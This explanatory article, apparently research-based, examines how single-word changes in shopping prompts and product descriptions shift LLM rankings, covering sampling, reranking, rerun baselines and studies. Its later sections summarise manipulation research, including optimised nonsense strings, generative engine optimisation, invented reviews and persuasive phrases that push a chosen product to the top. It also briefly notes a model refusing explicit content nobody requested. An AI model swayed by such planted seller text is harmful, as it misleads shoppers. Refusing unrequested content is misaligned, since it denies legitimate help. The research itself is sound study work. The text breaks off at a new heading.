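# How one-word prompt changes alter the rankings that language models produce

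## How a language model ranks products and how changes in the list are measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. It computes what is likely to come next from the words so far, adds a piece, and repeats. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on LLMs, and people use them to choose things such as a phone, an accounting package or the most relevant of a hundred documents. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, cites a 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

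A language model asked to recommend a product tends to answer with a short list, and the wording of the request affects what is on it. If one buyer types "best CRM" (customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep track of their clients) and another types "top CRM", they may well get different lists even though they want the same thing. But they might have got different lists even if both had typed "best", because these systems often answer the same question differently from one time to the next. Measuring the effect of the one word means separating it from this variation, which requires some knowledge of how the model produces the list.

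### From prompt to list

The prompt is all the text that goes into the model, including instructions, the user's question and any item descriptions. Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in that vocabulary as a candidate for the next position in the text.

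*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model scores each token in its vocabulary. The network condenses the whole prompt into a list of numbers, *h*. It also has a list of numbers *wᵢ*, learned in training, for each token *i*. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two lists plus a constant, *zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ*. Only *h* changes with the prompt, but every word of the prompt can affect it, so replacing a single word can shift the score of every token at once, including tokens with no obvious connection to that word.

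Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)*

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the four are the opening tokens of four brand names:

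| Opening token (logit) | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A (2.5) | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Brand B (1.35) | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Brand C (1.0) | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Brand D (−1.0) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Temperature doesn't change the logits, but lowering it concentrates probability on the leader and raising it spreads the probability out. The contest between A and B depends on the margin, which is the gap between their logits, here 1.15. At temperature 1, the leader is exp(1.15), or about 3.2, times as likely as the runner-up.

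The software then picks a token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the one with the highest score, so brand A comes first every time. Under sampling it draws at random according to the probabilities, and at temperature 1 brand A comes first in about 64 answers out of 100. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. One common rule, top-p, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, that group is A, B and C, so brand D cannot be drawn.

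The model adds each token it chooses to the prompt, then runs the calculation again to choose the next one. When it writes a list, each product name depends on the names before it, so a different token near the top can change everything below. The model need not score every product and then sort the scores, as a shop's website might.

### Recall, search and reranking

The simplest way to get a ranking from an LLM is to ask for one and let the model answer from what it learned in training. The model is not given a catalogue, so a product can appear only if the model generates its name itself.

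Consumer assistants now often search before they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that asks the shopper clarifying questions, searches the internet and writes a buyer's guide. The search step, called retrieval, fetches pages or product records and adds their text to the prompt alongside the question. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent shopping questions through OpenAI's programming interface, the search returned an average of about 37 pages per answer, and the answer cited about three.

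In ChatGPT, the wording of a question also affects what kind of answer appears. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the assistant can show product options with pictures and details when a question suggests that the user wants to shop. Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants* reports from OpenAI's documentation that the selection can also draw on saved memories and a user's standing instructions, so two people who type identical words may be sending different prompts.

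Reranking is more controlled because an earlier search step supplies a fixed list of candidates and the model only has to put them in order. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) divides reranking methods into three types.

A pointwise reranker scores each candidate on its own. *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt of this type, which gives the model one passage and one query and has it answer True or False to whether the passage is relevant. The passage's score is the probability of the token "True", and sorting the passages by score gives the ranking. A pairwise reranker has the model choose the better of two candidates. In one version, it compares every pair and gives a candidate one point per win and half a point per tie. A listwise reranker puts many candidates into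 one prompt and has the model write out their order.

For 100 candidates, the pointwise method needs 100 calls to the model, while comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, though sorting algorithms reduce that number. Listwise reranking needs fewer calls, but the list may not fit into one prompt. Ma and colleagues, working with GPT-3 in late 2022, could fit ten passages, so they used a sliding window. With 20 candidates, the model orders positions 11 to 20, then the passages now in positions 6 to 15, then those in 1 to 10. A passage that starts near the bottom must rank high in every window to reach the top. Abdallah and colleagues rate sensitivity to the candidates' initial order as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise and high for listwise.

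### Where a word can change

A one-word change can occur in the user's question, the text about an item, or the ranking instructions. Ma and colleagues' listwise prompt contains only these three parts, with the passages first, then the query, then the line "Sort the Passages by their relevance to the Query." In commercial use, the shopper usually writes the question, the seller or a reviewer writes the item text, and a developer writes the instructions.

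The effect of a new word depends on whether it appears in the question, a product's description or the instructions. A new word in the question can affect every candidate. If the assistant searches the web, the word can change both which pages come back and how the model reads them. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* that rewording can do more damage in systems that search because different pages change which brands are available to recommend. (All four work at Unusual, a company with an interest in how AI systems present brands.) Under pointwise scoring, a new word in one product's description can change only that product's score. Under listwise ranking, it can also change the order of the other products, because all the descriptions are in the same prompt. A new word in the instructions, such as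 "usefulness" instead of "relevance", applies to every item for every user.

Changing one word of a prompt can preserve the request or alter it. Changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" is a synonym swap, which replaces a word with a near-synonym. Rewording the whole request, as in "recommend a CRM" for "what are the best CRMs?", is a paraphrase. Both preserve the request. Changing "CRM" to "AI CRM" asks for something else, so an unchanged list would be the worse answer. Jack and colleagues call changes that preserve the request cosmetic and changes that add a requirement, such as "AI", constraint-adding.

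### Measuring the change

An item's rank is its position in the list, and the most direct measure of a prompt change's effect is how many places the item moves. Rank is hard to use when an item drops off the list, because it no longer has a position. For assistants that write free text, researchers therefore often run a prompt many times and report the mention rate, the share of answers in which a brand or product appears. Others count how often the top item changes, which matters when people act only on the first suggestion.

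Estimating a mention rate precisely takes many runs. Jack and colleagues calculate that for a brand appearing in about half of the answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 20 percentage points either way after 20 runs and 17 after 30. A measured rise from 50% to 60% over that many runs may therefore be due to chance.

The standard score in research on search engines is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. On a set of web-search queries from 2019, Ma and colleagues' listwise prompt scored 0.658 and their pointwise prompt 0.598. The score uses human judgements of relevance to measure the quality of a ranking, so it can miss changes in order. If two equally relevant products swap places, nDCG@10 does not change, even though the swap affects their sellers.

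The usual measure for comparing two lists is Jaccard similarity, the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It is 1 when the lists contain the same items and 0 when they have none in common. Two lists of five products with three in common contain seven distinct products, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43, even though each list shares 60% of its items with the other. For lists of equal length, the shared fraction of each list is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard similarity. Replacing just one product in five lowers the similarity from 1 to 4/6, or about 0.67.

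Jaccard similarity ignores order, so a list and its exact reverse score 1. The score also depends on how the researchers recognise product names. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that their method treats "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products, which makes their overlaps lower bounds. Matching can also be too loose. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that an early brand count in one study found the accountancy firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers. That count looked for strings of letters anywhere in the text, so it also picked up the "ey" in words such as "they" and "money". The corrected count, which looked for whole words, was 437.

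### Why the same prompt gives different lists

Sampling is the obvious reason that the same prompt can produce different lists. In the toy example at temperature 1, two runs have about a 0.47 chance of naming the same brand first, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of each brand coming first. More than half of all pairs of runs would therefore put different brands first with no change to the prompt. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of agreement to about 0.76.

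Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, does not guarantee identical answers, and often the option is not available. For example, OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for developers who use the model through OpenRouter, notes that the temperature setting has no effect on the model.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the clearest demonstration that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to Qwen3-235B, a model with openly available weights, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight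 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the logits for one prompt depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The differences change the chosen token only where the top two logits are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found in a small model.

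Answers from assistants that search the web can also drift because web pages and search results change. Providers also update models and the systems around them, sometimes without announcing it. Żatuchin writes the total variation in a measure, such as the number of brands per answer, as the sum of variation due to sampling, the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model, change over time, and the interactions among these. Researchers studying wording want to measure only the variation due to phrasing.

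### The rerun baseline

Running the same prompt twice shows how much the lists vary from sampling alone. The similarity between the two lists is called the rerun baseline. If two wordings produce lists with a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and two runs of one wording also produce 0.5, the measure detects no effect from the new word. If the reruns have a similarity of 0.9, the new word has a large effect. The same comparison works for any other measure. In the toy example, sampling alone puts a different brand first 53% of the time, so a researcher who saw that rate after swapping in a synonym would have no evidence that the synonym changed the ranking.

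To isolate the effect of batching, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first ran every text twice under the same conditions, a control they say "is not optional". Their results also show why each experiment needs its own baseline. On the same model and hardware, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of steps for texts of 384 tokens in batches of 16, but at no steps for texts of 512 tokens.

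Baselines for brand and product lists vary just as widely. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 for ChatGPT's website, while *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study from Żatuchin's research group, reports values between 0.79 and 0.84. Some of the difference probably arises because the second study looked only for 50 brands chosen in advance, which leaves less room for lists to differ.

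The number of reruns a study needs depends on how much the prompts it compares differ. Żatuchin uses a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in average results that reflects real differences between prompts rather than chance. For the number of brands named in answers to 250 distinct questions, five runs each gave a reliability of 0.96. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs each gave 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. These figures call for some caution because a company with which Żatuchin is affiliated sells a product that uses the method, and because they come from a second version of the paper, which withdrew results that the first had computed from synthetic data. Still, one would expect lower reliability for the gift question, since versions of one question differ much less than questions about different subjects, and chance therefore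 accounts for more of the variation. Żatuchin's rule is that reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes a number of runs equal to four times the variance between reruns divided by the variance between prompts. For the gift question, the reliability of 0.27 at five runs implies about 54 runs for each version, though the interval allows anything from about 18 upwards.

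## Experiments that change words in the shopper's question

Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Whisperer*, ran the main controlled experiment on how the wording of a shopping question affects which brands a model mentions. They were concerned about manipulation, because people copy prompts from websites that collect them and chatbots suggest questions for users to click on, so whoever writes those prompts could choose words that favour a brand. The experiment measured how much such a person could change a brand's mention rate through wording alone.

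The researchers chose 77 product categories, such as laptops, vacuum cleaners and VPN services, and listed an average of about four well-known brands for each. They had ChatGPT rephrase and elaborate on "What is the best ...?" for each category and checked the results by hand, which left 449 questions. They then asked six open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families each question 1,000 times. All six models date from 2024 or earlier and are small, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models answered without web search, unlike the public assistants that Jack and colleagues used to test rewordings. The researchers counted an answer as mentioning Apple, for example, if "Apple" or "MacBook" appeared in its first 64 tokens (roughly 50 words).

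With a thousand answers per question, chance has little effect on the results. For a brand that appears in half of the answers, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points on one mention rate and about 4.4 points on the difference between two. Lin and colleagues also checked this variation by collecting two sets of 500 answers for each of 16 combinations of question, brand and model. The two counts never differed by more than four answers. For brands with a mention rate near 50%, a difference of 15 would be ordinary, so most of the 16 combinations probably involved brands that the models almost always or almost never mentioned. The 4.4-point margin is therefore a safer guide than this check to how much two mention rates could differ by chance.

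### Rewording the whole question

The first comparison was between paraphrases. The average gap in a brand's mention rate ranged from 3.6 points for the steadiest model to 18.6 for the least steady. The paper's text defines this gap as the difference between a brand's mention rates under its best and worst wordings, but its description of the plots refers to pairs of wordings in general. If the text is right, these figures are averages of each brand's largest gap.

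The largest gap was the full 100 points. Google's Gemma never mentioned Instant Pot when answering one question about pressure cookers and always mentioned it when answering another. But in the first question the shopper asks for "cooking performance, durable construction, and overall convenience", while in the second the shopper asks for consistent pressure, easy controls and extras "such as multiple cooking presets or a digital display". Presets and a display are features of electric cookers like the Instant Pot. In Jack and colleagues' terms, the second wording adds constraints, so some change in the answer is reasonable.

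The features may not explain the whole difference, because the two questions also open differently, with "I'm curious to know your preference" and "Can you recommend the ultimate". The same two openings produced a gap of 99.9 points for Dyson among vacuum cleaners. An answer to the "preference" opening may begin with a disclaimer that the model has no preferences, and the 64-token limit could then cut the answer off before a brand name appears. This is a guess, and it can't be a general rule, because Mistral mentioned Google in 95.5% of answers to an email question with the "preference" opening. The email question that produced no mentions of Google asked for end-to-end encryption, which people usually get from specialist providers.

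A question about web browsers is a fairer test. Both versions ask for a recommendation based on speed, security and compatibility with different websites, and most people would treat them as the same question. Yet the smallest model, Qwen, mentioned Chrome in 9.3% of answers to one version and 57.8% of answers to the other.

### Swapping synonyms

Lin and colleagues next replaced individual words, to keep the request more constant. Existing synonym dictionaries gave odd results, such as "raw" for "newest", so they compiled their own for shopping questions, with 94 words in 36 groups. Even a small dictionary produces many versions of a question that contains several replaceable words, and one question had 6,144 possible versions.

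Collecting 1,000 answers to every version would have taken too long, so the researchers used a shortcut. For each version *x* of a question, they calculated

*ℓ(x) = −log p(the answer begins with a word in T | x)*

where *T* is the set of words that count as mentioning the brand. A low value of *ℓ* means that the model is likely to open its answer with the brand's name. They kept the version with the lowest value, collected 1,000 answers to it and compared the mention rate with that of the original question. Repeating this for every question and every brand in its category gave 1,809 pairs of questions per model.

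The average gain was small, ranging from 0.43 to 2.05 points across the six models for brands that appeared in between 0.1% and 50% of answers to the original question. The search was designed to help the brand, so a randomly chosen synonym would probably help even less. The largest gain, however, was 78.3 points. The results were similar when the researchers reversed the search to suppress a brand. Average losses within the first 64 tokens were 0.19 to 3.10 points for brands that started at 5% or more, and maximum losses were between 10.1 and 98.2 points, depending on the model.

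The search could probably be improved, because it scores only how the answer begins, and a model may open with a general remark and name the brand a sentence later. A prompt writer with more money could collect answers to many versions of the prompt and keep the version that works best.

The paper's main worked example changes the wording of a question to Llama 3 about games consoles. "The ultimate video game console" became "the superior video game console", and "diverse gaming options" became "dissimilar gaming options". The altered question raised Xbox's mention rate by 55.9 percentage points in long answers, and from 18.9% to 51.8% in the first 64 tokens. The text lists only these two replacements, but the printed questions contain a third, "appropriate for" in place of "suitable for". "Dissimilar" is also a poor substitute for "diverse". The example shows a large effect from three changes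 together, so it can't show the effect of any single word.

Other printed pairs do differ by exactly one word:

| Question and brand | Word changed | Model | Mention rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, Shell | ultimate → premier | Gemma | 10.3% | 57.4% |
| Gas station, Shell | ultimate → premier | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.7% | 90.1% |
| Investment platform, Fidelity | superior → premier | Llama 3 | 48.9% | 79.3% |
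| Investment platform, Fidelity | superior → premier | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 56.7% |
| Digital camera, Canon | best → premier | Qwen | 29.4% | 50.3% |

The first four rows count mentions anywhere in the full answer, and the last row counts only mentions in the first 64 tokens. These rows are the study's clearest cases of a one-word effect. Each rate is based on 1,000 answers, so gains of 21 to 48 points are far outside sampling error. The version with the most replaced words did not always produce a model's largest gain.

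Lin and colleagues suggest that a word may favour a brand because the two often appear together in training text. Their example is "reliable", a word people often use when writing about Netflix. It led models to recommend Netflix almost every time it appeared in a question about streaming services. But they could not find a word like this for every question on which the method worked well.

### Why the average and the maximum are so far apart

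The average gain can be about 1 point even though the maximum is 78, because the maximum comes from the most responsive of thousands of cases and tends to grow as more are tried. The average estimates what a prompt writer can expect from running the search on a typical question and brand.

If one swap in 1,000 raises a brand's mention rate by 50 points and the rest do nothing, the average gain is 0.05 points. But someone who tries 1,809 swaps has an 84% chance of finding at least one that gains 50 points. A marketing company that can choose its wording, and perhaps also which product to promote, needs only one such swap, so it should care about the largest gain. That figure greatly overstates what to expect when a shopper happens to type "premier" instead of "best", because the shopper hasn't tested many swaps and picked the most effective one.

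Taking the best of many results can also turn noise into an apparent effect. If wording had no influence and every brand had a true mention rate of 50%, a researcher who compared 1,809 pairs, with 20 answers to each question, would still measure a largest gain of around 50 points by luck. With 1,000 answers to each question, the largest gain would be about 8 points. A gain of 78.3 points cannot be luck with that many answers, but the same gain with only 20 answers per question would deserve much more suspicion.

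The average can also hide changes, because losses cancel gains. If one swap raises a brand by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, the average gain is zero, even though both changed the list. A small average gain is therefore good evidence that this search seldom helps a chosen brand by much, but weaker evidence that lists stay the same when words change. Żatuchin points out that measuring variation from phrasing requires a sample of different phrasings, so more answers to the same question would not show how much wording affects the lists.

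### What shoppers noticed and picked

Lin and colleagues then tested whether people would notice the altered questions and whether the answers would influence them. They recruited 845 US adults through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and used six pairs of questions, three for Gemma and three for Llama 3. Each person imagined shopping for one product, read either the original or the altered question, and read one of the model's answers to it. The researchers picked pairs with especially large gains, as a manipulative prompt writer would, so the results describe strong cases rather than typical synonym swaps.

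Participants rated the questions and answers on clarity, bias, satisfaction and similar qualities. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the ratings for the original and altered versions were statistically equivalent, meaning any difference was smaller than a margin the researchers had set. One exception was the altered question about games consoles, which participants rated 0.8 points less clear on a seven-point scale. In a few other comparisons, they preferred the altered version.

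The table gives the percentage of participants who said they would pick the promoted brand and the percentage who listed it among the brands the answer recommended. An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase.

| Product | Would pick it: original question | Altered question | Noticed it: original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 25.0% | 57.1%* | 33.8% | 80.0%* |
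| Internet provider | 23.9% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 78.2%* |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6% | 41.4%* | 22.7% | 58.6%* |
| Games console | 0.0% | 11.2%* | 18.3% | 64.8%* |
| Investment platform | 14.1% | 40.3%* | 38.0% | 58.4%* |
| Laptop | 5.3% | 7.1% | 61.3% | 74.3% |

More people noticed the brand in five of the six categories, and more people picked it in four. Nearly two-thirds of the participants who saw an answer to the altered console question noticed the promoted brand, but only about one in nine would have picked it. The chance that people named the brand as the top recommendation fell by 5.9% for every ten words later it appeared in the answer. Participants chose for an imagined shopping trip after reading a single answer, so the results are better evidence that wording can steer attention than that it would change sales.

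### Temperature and transfer to closed models

The main experiment used each model's default temperature. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues repeated it on Gemma at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 as well as the default of 0.7. The gains from synonym swaps were larger at lower temperatures. With paraphrases, very large gaps became less common as the temperature rose. This is to be expected, because at a low temperature a change in the most likely token affects nearly every answer. A developer who lowers the temperature to get consistent lists may therefore make them more sensitive to wording, though the evidence for this comes from one small model.

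The search for synonyms needs access to a model's logits, which companies often do not provide. A prompt writer could instead search on an open model and hope that the result also works on a closed one. To test this, the researchers took the most successful question pairs from four of the open models and tried them on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Most combinations transferred weakly or not at all. The exception was instruction-tuned Llama 3, whose relative gains had a correlation of 0.86 with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That figure deserves some caution, because relative gains are very large when the original mention rate is close to zero (a rise from 0.1% to 10% is a gain of 9,900%), and a handful of such cases can dominate a correlation. The Shell and Fidelity results are more direct evidence that the same single word can change how often two unrelated models mention a brand.

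### Grammar, typing errors and dialect

Real shoppers also differ in grammar, spelling and dialect. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a York University master's thesis, tested grammar and spelling by asking three models for ten film recommendations. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Each of the 200 original requests had 127 grammatical variants and six variants with typing errors. The grammatical variants combined seven features of everyday speech, such as dropping "am" from "I am open-minded" or changing "don't want any" to "ain't want no".

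Lacalamita set the temperature to zero and ran each original request ten times as a baseline. Average Jaccard similarities were 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.95 for Llama and 0.93 for DeepSeek, so most titles stayed the same. The thesis then compares the recommended films on their average IMDb rating and on the number of people who had rated them, a measure of popularity.

Grammar made almost no difference to the average rating. The estimated effects ran from −0.026 to +0.030 on IMDb's ten-point scale, about the same size as the variation between reruns. Grammar had a somewhat clearer effect on popularity. All seven features shifted Llama's list towards films with about 12% to 19% more votes. Three features had a smaller effect on GPT-4o-mini, and none had a significant effect on DeepSeek.

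Typing errors had much larger effects, especially misplaced spaces and scrambled letters inside words. With misplaced spaces, Llama recommended films with about five times as many votes and an average rating 0.63 points higher. Popularity rose by roughly 88% for DeepSeek and 16% for GPT-4o-mini. Every statistically significant change in popularity, whether from grammar or typing errors, was a shift towards better-known films.

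Not all of these changes preserve the request. The scrambled version of one request turned "watched" into "wceahtd" and "searching" into "shncierag". The viewer had also asked to avoid "any over-marketed fluff", which became "any oevr-metkeard fluff". A model that can't decode that phrase loses the instruction to avoid heavily promoted films, so it may well list blockbusters. About 6% of Llama's responses to requests with typing errors did not contain a usable list, and some were refusals to provide explicit content that nobody had asked for.

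Lacalamita tested whole dialects only on a separate privacy task. The evidence on recommendations comes from Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*. They gave models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20, wording the question in Southern American English, Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. The 8-billion-parameter version chose 2.5 and 2.1 more, respectively. OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, showed little consistent effect.

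These average effects are large, unlike those from synonym swaps. One likely reason is that dialect carries information about the person asking and a model can associate it with a cuisine, so the effects point in the same direction and do not cancel. However, the questions were not perfectly matched. One Southern version uses the phrase "down-home restaurants", which hints at American food, while its Indian English counterpart uses "proper good restaurants". Venkateswaran and colleagues also drew a new list of restaurants for each dialect, so the comparison relies on averages over many lists and cannot show how any one list would have changed.

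### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small by late-2026 standards. Newer controlled tests exist, but they are less directly relevant to one-word changes in product questions.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the effect of wording from that of sampling. Four models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B, answered 402 questions about facts and arithmetic, each in seven equivalent wordings and five times per wording. Two answers to a question were more likely to differ in correctness when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs of one wording disagreed in only 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. The size of the effect may not carry over to recommendations, which, unlike these questions, usually have several defensible answers.

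*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) is closer in subject. It measures how often a misleading web page fools a model that recommends products. As a check, the researchers reworded the shopper's question in two ways and reran two models on 75 products. For one model, the rate at which the page fooled it fell from 46.7% to 44.0% with the first rewording and 42.7% with the second. For the other, the rate rose from 70.7% to 76.0% with the first and was unchanged with the second. The largest change was a net four products out of 75, too few to distinguish from chance. The rates also don't show how many individual results changed, since ten products changing one way and ten the other would leave the rate at 70.7%.

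*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured how much brand mentions vary in a current commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the wording stays fixed. Each of 54 questions about business software was asked three times per round, in several rounds between September and November 2026, and four brands were tracked per question. In the rounds compared for stability, about 200 of the 216 combinations of brand and question had the brand in all three answers or in none. Between 94.5% and 97.5% of those kept the same pattern in the next round compared, up to a month later, and none switched between always and never appearing.

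The question mattered a great deal. Żatuchin scored forecasts by their average squared error, where lower is better. For answers given eight hours after the last ones used in the forecast, forecasts from a brand's record on the same question scored 0.026, while those based mainly on its record across questions scored 0.105. But the questions differed in topic, language and the buyer's country, which are much bigger changes than a synonym. This model's answers varied little when the same question was rerun, which would make the effect of a one-word change easier to detect, but the experiment did not test one.

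## Experiments that change the text about a product

To test how sellers' text affects rankings, researchers keep the shopper's question fixed and add a phrase to one product's description, or reword what is already there. Some edits, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", give the model a reason to prefer the product if they are true. A sensible shopper might respond to that claim too, so a model that does so isn't obviously making a mistake. Other edits, such as a note about a serial number, have no bearing on the purchase and should not change the ranking.

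### Nonsense strings and optimised prose

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) ran one of the earliest experiments of this kind. They gave Llama 2, an open model, a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. The model almost never listed the ColdBrew Master, priced at $199. The researchers then used a search algorithm to find a string of mostly meaningless tokens and added it to the machine's description. With the string added, the model usually listed the machine first.

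The researchers ran the model 200 times with the string and 200 times without it, and plotted the machine's rank in every run. The string shifted the whole distribution of ranks, but its effect varied between runs. When the researchers shuffled the catalogue before each run, the string improved the machine's rank in about 40% of runs, made no difference in about 60% and lowered it in a few. Comparing just one answer with the string and one without could therefore have suggested that the string helped, did nothing or hurt. For the QuickBrew Express, which usually ranked second, a string found with the catalogue in a fixed order was about as likely to hurt the machine's rank as to help it once the order varied. Strings found while shuffling the catalogue were more reliable.

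Later work suggests that readable text is more effective than nonsense. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 ways of editing a description on 729 products and other items, using four language models as rankers. (GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing content so that AI systems show it more prominently.) They measured each edit by its normalised rank gain:

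*gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)*

A gain of 1 means that an item moved from last place to first, and 0 means that it did not move. On the main ranker, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, optimised strings produced gains of 0.013 to 0.031, or at most about a third of a place in a list of ten. The best of the simple rewriting styles produced a gain of 0.125, about one place. The most effective method tried many pieces of persuasive text and kept those that the ranker placed highest. It produced a gain of 0.179, about 1.6 places, and moved 24% of items into first place.

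These gains depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Nimase and colleagues scored one earlier method's edited descriptions twice on the same model. The average gain was 0.25 with the earlier method's evaluation script and 0.05 with their own. The two scripts format the prompt and word the query differently, and only the newer one takes the median over ten product orders. The researchers did not test these differences separately, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

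Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report far larger effects on stronger models. Their method, CORE, adds text to a product's listing and revises it based on the resulting rankings. They tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, using lists of ten products from Amazon's search results in 15 categories. The target was always the last product in the list, which almost never reached the top five without the added text. With the most effective type of text, it ranked first in 80.3% of trials, in the top three in 86.6% and in the top five in 91.4%.

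Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap between 24% and 80%. They used different models and products, and Nimase and colleagues tested every item in each list rather than only the last. CORE's best results also came from whole arguments and invented customer reviews, which give a model much more to respond to than a word or phrase. The 80% figure measures what a determined seller might achieve and is weak evidence about the effect of a small edit.

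### Persuasive phrases

*Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary marketing phrases on three sizes of Llama, Mistral Large 2, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers used ten fictitious products in each of three categories: coffee machines, cameras and books. Each prompt contained all ten products in random order and a vague request for suggestions. A model could recommend as many products as it liked, so the researchers recorded both how often the target product appeared and its position in the list. They repeated each test 100 times.

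In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the target's description to include one type of persuasion. It also paraphrased the other nine descriptions so the target would not stand out. The table gives the range of average changes across the six models.

| Persuasion added | Recommendation rate, coffee machines (points) | Recommendation rate, cameras (points) | Position when recommended, both categories |
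|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof (popularity) | +9.8 to +20.3 | +14.2 to +22.4 | up 0.4 to 1.3 places |
| Discount | +9.5 to +37.4 | +17.5 to +22.3 | from down 0.1 to up 2.0 |
| Authority (expert approval) | −20.0 to +15.0 | −13.3 to +20.0 | up 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Scarcity (limited stock) | −22.0 to −13.5 | −22.6 to −17.3 | down 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Exclusivity (for a select group) | −30.1 to −23.7 | −46.0 to −16.3 | down 0.6 to 1.8 |

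Claims of scarcity and exclusivity both made products less visible, although they are common in advertising to people. A popularity claim made products more visible in both categories, while an expert's approval raised visibility with some models and lowered it with others.

These averages include only the products whose results changed by a statistically significant amount, so they overstate the typical effect. For example, the 20.3-point gain from social proof on the largest Llama is the average for only three of the ten coffee machines. If the other seven had not changed, the average over all ten would be about 6 points. Exclusivity affected many more machines, with significant changes for at least nine of the ten on four of the six models.

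Filandrianos and colleagues also asked marketing experts to write a sentence to end each product description. Adding "This is the most popular choice among customers!" had a larger effect than the subtler rewrites. Depending on the model, it raised recommendation rates by 21.7 to 42.1 points and led to significant changes for six to ten products.

A related test compared advertising a discount with halving the price without mentioning the change. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, halving the price raised the recommendation rate by an average of 1.3 points across the three products with significant changes. The discount claims in the table raised it by at least 22 points, although the price stayed the same and the advertised discounts averaged only about 26%. A shopper comparing the products on price would want the actual price cut to have the larger effect.

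The effects were weaker on real Amazon listings. Among laptops, a popularity claim significantly raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rate for three products, from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that a new phrase has less effect in real listings because they are longer and already contain sales language. Descriptions of pet chew toys on Amazon averaged about 900 characters, compared with 220 for the fictitious coffee machines.

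### Simulated shops

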